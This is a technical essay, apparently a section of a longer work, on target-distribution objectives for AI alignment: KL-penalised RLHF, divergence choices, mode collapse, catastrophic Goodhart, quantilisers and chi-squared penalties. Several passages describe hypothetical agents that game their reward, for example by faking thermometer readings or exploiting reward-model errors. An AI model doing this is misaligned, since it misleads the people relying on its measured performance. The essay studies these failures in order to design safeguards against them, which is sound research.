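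One proposal measures a person's well-being by log evidence, the log-probability of what the person observes under their own model. This has some appeal for body temperature, which in a healthy person is nearly always close to what the body "expects". It works badly for a tenant who has spent years in a cold flat. Suppose she has come to expect a cold room on 90% of days, a comfortable one on 9% and a hot one on 1%. Keeping the flat cold every day gives an average log evidence of −0.105, while keeping it comfortable gives −2.41, so a controller that maximised this measure would leave the heating off.

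It could also improve the score by changing what she expects. In October, a cold flat will surprise a new tenant who expects comfort. By March it will surprise her much less, so her log evidence will have risen although the flat is no warmer. Philosophers and economists call a version of this problem adaptive preference, in which people in bad circumstances learn to want less. But the tenant's score can rise even if she still hates the cold as much as ever, because she has stopped expecting anything else.

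The proposal also counts an agent as aligned with a person to the extent that its behaviour is probable under the person's model. Predictability is useful in a machine that shares a house with people, but people can expect things they don't want. If the household expects the controller to break down one day in ten, a controller that never breaks down is less probable under the household's model than one that does, and so counts as less aligned. A swindler may also behave exactly as his victim expects until he takes the money.

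The claim about caution rests on the reverse KL, which heavily penalises an agent for causing outcomes that a person considers almost impossible. If the person's model gives an outcome a probability of one in a million, an agent that makes it certain incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. This discourages some accidents, though a small chance of a catastrophe may add little to the total. It equally discourages a cure that the patient considered just as unlikely. Because the penalty depends on how unexpected an outcome is, the agent would need another way to identify which surprises are welcome.

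### Whether an expectation can be a desire

All of these difficulties arise because people don't always want what they expect. The simplest reply is that a person's model contains both forecasts and a preference distribution, and that well-being should depend only on the preference distribution. This resolves the case of the cold flat, but it gives up much of the proposal's appeal, because the AI must now learn what the tenant prefers separately from what she predicts, as any other system that learns human values must.

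Another reply, familiar from the dark-room problem, is that some expectations don't adapt. However long the tenant lives in the cold, her body will keep shivering to hold its core near 37 °C, as if it still expected that temperature. This reply is convincing for warmth and food, because evolution has had a long time to set those expectations. It is much less convincing for privacy, fair treatment or a reasonable rent, where people's expectations do adapt and where much of the difficulty of alignment lies.

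Philosophers have debated whether a desire could be a kind of belief. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that the strength of a desire can't in general equal the strength of the belief that its object would be good. In standard decision theory, learning that something is true doesn't change how desirable it is, but it can change one's confidence that it is good. Huw Price replied in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) that the relevant belief is about how likely the thing is to be good, supposing that it happens. That version avoids Lewis's conflict. Active inference makes a bolder claim that neither philosopher defends, which is that wanting a warm flat is a matter of predicting one. Even if Price is right, believing that warmth would be good is different from believing that the flat will be warm.

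Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, offer a more modest defence. They argue that "belief" in active inference is a mathematical term for any probability distribution, and that the preference distribution plays the role of a desire. On this view, predictions and preferences differ in how an agent responds when the world and the distribution disagree. If a tenant expects a warm flat and finds it cold, she treats the expectation as a prediction by revising it, or as a preference by turning up the boiler. An AI that watches her can tell these apart only if the boiler works. If the heating has been broken for years, she puts on a coat whether or not she minds the cold, so her behaviour gives the AI little evidence about which of her expectations she would revise.

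## Training language models toward a target distribution

Matching a distribution over outcomes is hard for most agents because they have to estimate how often each outcome occurs. A language model's outcome is the text it generates, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole text. Developers can therefore train the model toward a target distribution over texts without modelling any environment.

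Suppose the company that makes the heating controller also trains a language model to advise customers. When someone asks how to warm a cold room, the starting model replies "bleed the radiator" 30% of the time, "change the thermostat's battery" 20%, and "open a window" 50%. Only the first two replies work.

### The target behind the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward r(x) for each text x, with a penalty for departing from the starting model, which serves as the reference policy π₀:

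$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

This objective has a Boltzmann target, τ(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β[ln τ(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z]. When we substitute this into J, the two terms in ln π₀ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ln\tau(x)-\ln\pi(x)+\ln Z\big]=\beta\big[\ln Z-D(\pi\,\|\,\tau)\big].$$

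Neither β nor Z depends on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from τ. If a working reply has a reward of 1 and β is 0.455, the target gives the three replies probabilities of 54%, 36% and 10%.

| Policy | Average reward | D(π‖π₀) | J | D(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (30%, 20%, 50%) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Always "bleed the radiator" | 1.00 | 1.204 | 0.452 | 0.616 |
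| Both working replies (60%, 40%, 0) | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.105 |
| Target (54%, 36%, 10%) | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.732 | 0 |

The penalty ranks the model that always gives one correct reply below the starting model, which is wrong half the time.

The effect of β depends on how good the starting model is. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the setting that makes a share μ of the target's outputs correct when the starting model is correct with probability A:

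$$\frac1\beta=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\ln\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

For a target that is 90% correct, β must be 0.23 if the starting model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the starting model is already correct 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the target is the starting model itself. Dymetman recommends choosing μ and calculating β from it. This is sensible, because a developer can explain "90% correct" to someone else more easily than "β = 0.23".

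### Training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for τ as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the target is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a working reply are even, the evidence favours working replies by 9 to 1, and the posterior probability is 90%. Training by reverse KL is then variational inference, restricted to the distributions the network can represent.

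Inference of this kind made the heating controller act as if nights would be mild, because conditioning on success also meant conditioning on good luck. This can't happen when a language model writes a single text, because no chance event comes between its choice and the outcome. If the model also searches the web or waits for a customer's answer, the problem can return, and developers then need the same remedy as for the heating controller.

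Treating the goal as a target distribution also separates writing the target from approximating it. For a chatbot that never swears, a developer can give every text containing a swear word zero probability and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts. (The paper's formula reverses the condition, but its explanation is correct.) The developer can then train a network towards that target, or leave the starting model unchanged and discard any draft that contains a swear word. Korbak and colleagues point out that this separation distinguishes a target that misstates what people want from a model that approximates a good target badly. A developer can test for the first problem without training by sampling drafts, reweighting them and showing people the result.

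Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much the evidence should count. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) sets the reward to ln φ(x), where φ(x) is a text's score. This suits a person who chooses among texts with probabilities proportional to their scores. Suppose customers prefer "bleed the radiator" to "change the battery" 60% of the time, so its score is 1.5 times as high, and the starting model also favours it by 3 to 2. With β = 1, the target multiplies the two ratios, giving odds of 2.25 to 1. With β = 0.1, the value used in one of the paper's tests, on sentiment, the target raises the scores to the tenth power, as if ten independent customers had all agreed, and the odds become 86 to 1.

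A model that matched this second target perfectly would almost never mention the battery, even though four customers in ten prefer that reply. The target itself causes this loss of variety, so neither a better training algorithm nor a different divergence would fix it. Korbak and colleagues accept that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also note that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In two earlier projects they cite, pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

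### Whether the starting model deserves its place

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation is the wrong objective for a language model even when the reward is perfect. If one text has the highest reward, the policy that maximises reward writes only that text. They cite studies of translation, summarising, story writing and other tasks in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less varied. They conclude that the good results come from minimising a divergence, because this works well without reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning without a divergence degenerates.

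This is good evidence that the penalty helps in practice, but it doesn't show that the starting model's frequencies are worth preserving. The starting model recommends the battery 20% of the time because of how often such advice appeared in its training text. A customer with a cold room wants the reply most likely to work, and doesn't benefit when the model picks at random among the good replies. If the company wants ten different suggestions, it can reward the model for each suggestion that would help if the previous ones had failed. This rewards useful variety directly, whereas keeping the model close to web text produces variety only as a side effect.

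On this view, the penalty is a practical aid to training. It keeps the model's replies varied and slows the model's changes so that the reward model can keep up. Other ways of limiting each training update might work just as well.

The starting model is a reasonable reference for a system meant to predict or to report what people know, because its probabilities carry information. Suppose a customer asks whether an old boiler will last the winter, and the model's text reflects a 30% chance of failure. Training that favours the single best-scoring answer would make the model answer "yes" every time. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about translation and question answering, where a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and where combining several outputs often gives a better answer than taking the most probable one. The starting model is a much weaker reference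 for a system meant to act.

### Controlling frequencies across outputs

Some goals apply to a model's outputs as a whole rather than to each text. For example, a company might want half the people in its model's stories to be women. In 2021, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced a method, which Go and colleagues call generation with distributional control, for meeting such goals. The developer defines features φᵢ(x) of a text x, such as whether it has more female than male pronouns, and sets a desired average for each. If every text must meet a requirement, such as containing a certain word, the desired average is 1.

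Many distributions satisfy a given set of averages. The method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, as minimum discrimination information does when a household states its preferences incompletely. The solution is an exponential family:

$$\tau(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\varphi_i(x)\Big),$$

with the coefficients λᵢ chosen so that the averages come out right. (A feature that must hold in every text needs an infinite coefficient, which amounts to giving all other texts a probability of zero.)

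Suppose the heating company's model writes short profiles of fictional employees, and 20% are about women, but the company wants 50%. For a yes-or-no feature, Dymetman's formula for 1/β also gives λ, which is ln(0.5/0.5) + ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.386. The target multiplies the probability of every profile of a woman by 4 and then normalizes. Before normalization, the total weight is 0.8 for women and 0.8 for men, so each group ends up with half the probability. The target's divergence from the starting model is 0.223 nats.

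The other features of the profiles can change too. Suppose half of the original profiles were of engineers, 5% of whom were women, and half were of call-centre staff, 35% of whom were women.

| | Starting model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Women among all profiles | 20% | 50% |
| Women among engineers | 5% | 17% |
| Women among call-centre staff | 35% | 68% |
| Engineers among all profiles | 50% | 36% |

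The company gets exactly the average it requested, but also fewer engineers and a call centre staffed mostly by women. It can add constraints on the share of engineers and the share of women in each job. The method changes the starting model only as much as the stated constraints require, so any stereotype the developer doesn't mention can persist or even grow.

An ordinary reward with a KL penalty can produce the same target. When β is 1, this takes a reward of 1.386 for each profile of a woman. But the developer would have to know that number, and it changes with the starting model. If 40% of the starting model's profiles had been about women, the same reward would give 73%. Without the penalty, any positive reward would make every profile about a woman. The practical advantage of distributional control is that it computes the reward from the frequency the developer specifies.

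The method trains the model by sampling texts and giving each one the signal τ/p − 1, where τ/p is the forward-KL signal also used for the goal-reaching agents. At the start, τ/p is 2.5 for a profile of a woman and 0.625 for a profile of a man, so the signals are +1.5 and −0.375. At the target, both ratios are 1 and both signals are 0. The developer usually knows τ only up to the constant Z, which the method estimates from the same samples.

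### Four divergences on small models

Go and colleagues extended this algorithm to any f-divergence in a method called f-DPG. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the sum of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. Most of their tests used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters.

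Reverse KL produced the most positive text in the sentiment test, but also the least varied, and it did badly on the other three measures of distance from the target. In four tests that required a particular word, the forward KL algorithm did worst, even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL. They suggest that noise caused this. The starting model used "Wikileaks" in about 8 texts per million, so the first text to contain it would have had a ratio of 125,000, and most batches would have contained none.

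Reverse KL gave the best results when the target was a set of biographies that all mentioned science, with a balance of female and male pronouns, though its outputs were apparently less varied. In another test, a classifier rated how favourably the model wrote about religious groups. Training raised the average rating for Muslims from 68% to 80% of the average for Christians. The starting model was already close to this target, and total variation did poorly because its training signal jumps between two values however small the remaining error is.

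Jensen-Shannon divergence balanced meeting the goal and keeping variety well in every comparison that measured both. The differences between the divergences persisted in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Go and colleagues expected them to hold for larger models. That is a long extrapolation, since 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. When Go and colleagues gave the network enough capacity to represent the target exactly, reverse KL still lost variety early in training but later recovered it.

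### Keeping only the correct answers

Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on tasks where a program can check each answer, such as mathematics and code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Models trained this way get more answers right on the first attempt, but over many attempts they can solve fewer problems than the starting model, because they repeat the same few solutions.

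In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) define the target distribution explicitly. The target gives wrong answers zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of correct ones, so the heating company's target would be 60% "bleed the radiator" and 40% "change the battery". They approximate it using α-divergences, with α ranging from 0 (forward KL) to almost 1 (reverse KL).

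Their test used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. The main comparison was with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

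| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Low values of α kept the most problems solvable, and high values made single attempts more reliable. The entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs, a measure of their variety, fell from 4.1 nats to 2.6 under GRPO without a penalty, but only to 3.9 at α = 0.25. On one problem, GRPO without a penalty produced sixteen identical proofs.

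Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of variety on reverse KL. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the GRPO model that lost the most variety had no KL penalty and therefore no target distribution. The fairer comparison is between forward KL and GRPO with β = 0.1, which minimises reverse KL from nearly the same target. Forward KL had a success rate 1.1 percentage points higher in one attempt and solved two more of the 200 problems in 256 attempts. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as α = 0.9 without any explicit target.

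None of the models came close to its target. If the penalty applies to whole proofs, as the paper's formula implies, then with β = 0.1 the target distribution should produce correct proofs over 99% of the time for a problem that the starting model solves in 1% of attempts. The trained model solved 60.7% of problems in a single attempt. The results therefore depend on both the divergence and how far each method had moved the model in 200 training steps. Kruszewski and colleagues also capped the training signal because low values of α were unstable without a cap, so their α = 0 isn't exactly forward KL.

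Other evidence on which direction of KL works better is mixed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* favoured reverse KL for mathematics, but Dymetman cites *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which found that replacing reverse KL with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon improved results for both single and repeated attempts.

### Why small penalties can lead to collapse

A developer who wants only correct answers can bring the Boltzmann target close to the correct-answers-only target by lowering β toward 0. With β = 0.1, the heating company's target already gives "open a window" less than one chance in 20,000. But the developer can't use reverse KL to train toward the correct-answers-only target itself. A standard language model gives every text some probability, so its reverse KL from a target that gives any text zero probability is infinite. Setting β to 0 in the standard objective removes the penalty,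 and every policy that is always correct then gets the same score, including one that repeats a single answer.

Dymetman argues that small values of β cause trouble before that point. Dividing J by β gives the reward a weight of 1/β while the divergence keeps a weight of 1, so as β shrinks, a small gain in correctness eventually outweighs any loss of variety. If the network can't represent the target, the most correct policy it can represent may be one that has memorised a few answers.

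He demonstrates this with texts of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A text is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible texts. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so the first token can affect the third only through the second. The starting model produces a correct text about 35% of the time. At 1/β = 5, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous token. At 1/β = 10, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

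The policy's short memory explains the fall from nine texts to three, but not the fall from three to one. Copying is correct whichever token comes first, so the policy could have kept all three texts without losing reward, and spreading its probability over them would have reduced the KL penalty. Training must therefore have got stuck at a suboptimal policy. Dymetman found that a policy with full memory, which can represent the target exactly, also collapsed at small β, though much less when he started from a model already trained with a larger β.

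He hopes that forward KL will avoid the problem, but his own example shows a drawback. Within the same limited family, the best policy by forward KL covers the target's texts much better, but it is correct only about 39% of the time, barely more than the starting model. That may be acceptable for a developer who can check answers and discard the wrong ones, but it makes the policy nearly useless for anyone else.

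Maximising expected reward can also cause collapse without any KL term. Suppose the heating company's model has one adjustable score per reply, and each reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Gradient ascent on the average reward V changes the log-ratio between the two working replies at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(\text{radiator})}{\pi(\text{battery})}=\big[\pi(\text{radiator})-\pi(\text{battery})\big](1-V).$$

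Both replies have a reward of 1, but training reinforces the more common one more often, so its lead grows as long as the model still makes mistakes.

| Working replies | "Bleed the radiator" | "Change the battery" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 62% | 28% |
| 99% | 82% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

In the limit, the battery reply disappears, although the reward never favoured either working reply over the other. The KL-penalised target at 90% correct gives the two replies 54% and 36%, keeping their original 3 to 2 ratio. The numbers would differ in a real network, which shares its parameters among all its answers, but this effect is a more direct explanation than reverse KL of why GRPO lost variety without a penalty. It also suggests that training towards almost any explicit target would help, because the developer then has something to preserve besides the reward.

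### Variety and safety

In the Lean experiments, which concern the variety of answers, a wrong proof does no harm because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. It can therefore be worth accepting more failures to make a few more problems solvable. The model trained with α = 0.25 failed on 38% of single attempts, compared with 30% for GRPO without a penalty. That trade would be unacceptable if a failure meant advising a customer to block the boiler's flue. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that looser adherence to a checker could be more worrying when developers use such methods to align a model's behaviour.

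Go and colleagues ran tests that are more relevant to safety. Besides the pronoun and religion tests, they trained a model to write summaries of news articles in which every name also appears in the article. Training with the divergences increased the share of summaries that met this condition, and the summaries also became more similar to ones written by people. But these tests measure averages over harmless requests to small models. They give no evidence about how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave, or about failures too rare to appear in a training batch.

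If a reliable checker is available when the model is in use, the company can sample exactly from the correct-answers-only target by having the starting model write drafts until one passes. In the heating example, this takes two drafts on average, and customers receive the two working replies in a ratio of 3 to 2 and never the advice to open a window. If only 1% of drafts were acceptable, it would take 100 drafts on average. Training can reduce this number by making acceptable drafts more common. For this purpose, a model that makes some mistakes but still produces all the good answers is a better starting point than one that gives only a single reply.

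## Whether matching limits the damage from a wrong target

Developers usually make a language model's target by exponentiating a learned reward, so errors in the reward carry over into the target. Millidge's post on argmax recommends matching to limit the damage, because a maximiser seeks out the rare outcome that scores best by mistake, while a matcher aims at the far more numerous outcomes typical of the target.

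Suppose an agent's target makes each of a hotel's 100 rooms comfortable with probability 0.9 each day, independently of the others. The single most probable outcome is that all 100 rooms are comfortable, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A matcher typically gets about 90 comfortable rooms and almost never more than 98. If the hotel's computer reports 100 comfortable rooms only when it has a fault, a maximiser has a reason to cause the fault every day, while a matcher would produce that report about once in 38,000 days.

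The hotel gives up ten comfortable rooms a day for this protection, because the divergence objective penalises an agent for doing better than its target. The protection also depends on where the error is. If a different fault makes the computer report roughly 90 rooms as comfortable while the building freezes, a matcher has an incentive to cause that fault, just as policy W had an incentive to heat the thermometer.

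Millidge adds that a designer who works with probabilities can use Bayesian methods to allow for uncertainty about the goal. This helps only if the designer combines the possible goals correctly. Suppose a controller is 90% confident that the household's target for hot days is 45%, and 10% confident that the house has a new baby and the target is one in a billion. Averaging the two targets gives hot days a probability of 40%. Averaging their logarithms, as a maximiser does when it averages over possible rewards, gives them less than 10%.

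### Whether disasters have low entropy

Millidge also argues that many catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have low entropy, so the entropy bonus in the divergence objective discourages them. But entropy depends on which differences count as different outcomes.

Suppose the household's log has ten possible entries for ordinary evenings and one for "house burnt down". Ordinary evenings can then have an entropy of up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while a house that always burns down has an entropy of 0. The order reverses if the log instead records the positions of 100 objects. In an intact house, each object is in one of two usual places, which gives 69 nats. After a fire, the remains of each object could be in any of 1,000 places, which gives 691 nats. The entropy bonus is therefore more than 600 nats larger for the fire.

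A carefully written target cancels this effect, because splitting one outcome into many equally likely ones raises the entropy but also divides the outcome's target probability among them. A target made only by exponentiating a reward doesn't divide the probability this way, which is also why recording five levels of cold changed the household's target for comfort. Such a target gives each burnt arrangement the same weight, and there are about e⁶²¹ times as many burnt arrangements as intact ones. At a temperature β of 1, it would favour the intact house only if that house's reward were more than 621 higher. A reference distribution that makes fires rare can correct this, but the protection then comes from the reference rather than the entropy.

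### Errors in the exponent

If an outcome's reward is too high by e, the Boltzmann target multiplies that outcome's weight by exp(e/β). With the household's β of 0.35, every extra unit of reward multiplies the weight by 18.

Suppose the reference distribution gives a faulty thermometer a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between cold, comfortable and hot. The true reward is 1 for comfort and 0 for anything else, but a software error gives the faulty thermometer a reward of 3. A maximiser would cause the fault every day, while the target distribution assigns it to less than 0.1% of days. If the mistaken reward is 6, that share rises to 84%. Matching therefore protects against moderate errors, but the protection ends quite suddenly once exp(e/β) is large enough to offset the outcome's low reference probability.

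*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the size of errors or their rarity has the greater effect when ever larger errors have ever lower probabilities. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

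Light-tailed errors do little harm if they are independent of the true value under the starting policy. Because exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), the target reweights V exactly as it would if there were no error. For example, if V and X both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the target raises the average of each by 2, so half the apparent improvement is real. Kwa and his co-authors prove that the average of V grows without limit as β approaches 0, as long as V has no upper limit. (They state this for all light tails, but it fails for an exponential one, because exp(X/β) then has an infinite average once β is small enough.)

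With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds 15, for a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Neither change improves V. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise its average by at most 0.024.

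The result carries over to language models, because adding a given token to a text always has the same effect and the reward depends only on the finished text. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find one, because a model can't learn to exploit a text it never samples.

The same division between tails appears when an agent simply picks at random among outcomes whose reward is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors bring the average of V back to where it started, and sufficiently light-tailed ones let it grow without limit. Both results assume that V and X are independent. In one counterexample, V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is absent otherwise. It averages zero for every value of V, yet nearly all the outcomes with very high rewards are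 mediocre ones with large errors, so the average of V never grows past a modest limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because outcomes near the top of the band need smaller errors to pass the threshold.)

### How heavy the tails are

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve, except for the larger model's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

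Sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find token sequences with very high rewards. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama, yet the policy would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is reassuring about the errors the search could find, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain why optimising a reward model eventually lowered true quality in earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors in those experiments were not independent of quality.

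More recent work suggests that optimisation can produce heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to find nonsensical token sequences that a reward model scored highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. The reward used in training kept rising, while a second reward model's score for the same texts rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still be unreliable under a policy trained to exploit it.

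They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an outcome's probability more heavily. In the test with nonsensical sequences, the second model's score levelled off instead of falling. The same happened when they made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. However, they gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as the KL. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the larger penalty, and giving the KL penalty more weight might have achieved part of it.

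A simpler remedy is to cap the reward. In the thermometer example, a cap of 1 reduces the target probability of the fault from 84% to about three in a million. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a stock-trading agent. Real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### The low cost of a rare disaster

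Even a target with no errors gives weak protection against rare disasters under reverse KL. Suppose the household gives a house fire a target probability of one in a billion per day, and the controller causes one on 1% of days but otherwise matches the target. The divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\ln 0.99\approx 0.15\text{ nats}.$$

If comfort falls from 90% of days to 70%, with the other days split equally between cold and hot, the divergence is also about 0.15 nats. So the objective penalizes nearly two fires per heating season about as much as 36 additional uncomfortable days.

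This happens because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the target probability. Making the fire's target probability a thousand times smaller, at one in a trillion, raises the divergence only to 0.22 nats. For fires on 1% of days to produce as much divergence as a room that is hot every day, the household would have to set the fire's target probability below one in 10¹³². Nobody could read such a number as a frequency, so the target would no longer be easy to check.

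Using the evidence objective doesn't solve this if the reward is still ln τ. If the target gives a fire a probability of one in a billion, the fire's log probability is 20.6 nats below that of a comfortable day, while a cold day's is 2.9 nats below. One fire is therefore about as bad as seven cold days. In an ordinary reward function, the designer can make a fire a million times worse than a cold day without specifying how often fires should happen. With a target distribution, the designer has to use one number to set both how rare an outcome should be and how bad it is. As with burst pipes, a target probability of zero only helps if some available policy has no chance of causing a fire.

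The problem gets worse when the reference distribution is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many possible models of the person. Suppose one model with a probability of 1% predicts that the householder would block the boiler's flue half the time, and the others predict that she never would. The imitator then gives blocking the flue a probability of 0.005, so an agent that always blocks it diverges from the imitator by only 5.3 nats.

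The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator instead, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. If another model is plausible besides the 1% model, blocking the flue gets a probability of zero. The KL penalty is then at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's real behaviour. But plausible models may disagree so much that no policy stays close to the imitator, and the agent then has to ask for help.

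### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how much more likely an agent can make any outcome than it would be under a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that people would make. It ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that trades stocks without regard for whether it causes a crash.

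No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any harm c(x) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(x)]\le \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(x)].$$

The bound holds however wrong the score is. If one plan in a billion burns the house down, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most one chance in 100 million of picking such a plan. Drawing ten plans and taking the best gives the same bound, because each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful plan.

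The guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution produces harmful plans. If one base plan in 1,000 warms the thermometer, and these plans all score at the top, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 warms it 10% of the time. With q = 0.001, it always does. A designer who wants much better plans than people usually make needs a small q, which loosens the bound in proportion to 1/q. The bound covers only harms, so the quantiliser may drop something useful that the base plans did by accident.

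A quantiliser also has to choose among whole plans rather than one step at a time. Suppose a disaster takes ten separate steps, each with a base probability of 0.05. The base probability of all ten is about one in 10 trillion. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately can raise the probability of every step to 0.5, and the disaster then happens in about one in 1,000 runs.

### Chi-squared penalties on visited states

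The chi-squared divergence is the Tsallis divergence with r = 2:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{p_0(x)}-1,$$

where p₀ is the distribution under the base policy. For the house fire, with one in a billion as the base probability, it is about 100,000, compared with 0.15 for KL.

Picking from the top tenth of plans gives a KL of ln 10, a chi-squared of 9 and a highest density ratio of 10. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-billion disaster could become if a designer used each of these numbers as a limit.

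| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL of 2.3 nats | 13% |
| Chi-squared of 9 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Density ratio of 10 | 1 in 100 million |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to bound the loss of true reward. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation r above 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in average measured and true reward compared with the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

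$$\Delta V\ge\frac1r\Big(\Delta U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new heating policy raises the measured reward by 0.9 standard deviations. If the policy's chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the true reward could fall by up to 0.375 standard deviations. The guarantee allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states the base policy hardly visits, because the penalty discourages the new policy from visiting those states. But the designer has to know or guess r, and there is no guarantee for a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

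This divergence covers the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly smaller doses than the base policy looked like a minor change in actions but moved patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
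|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

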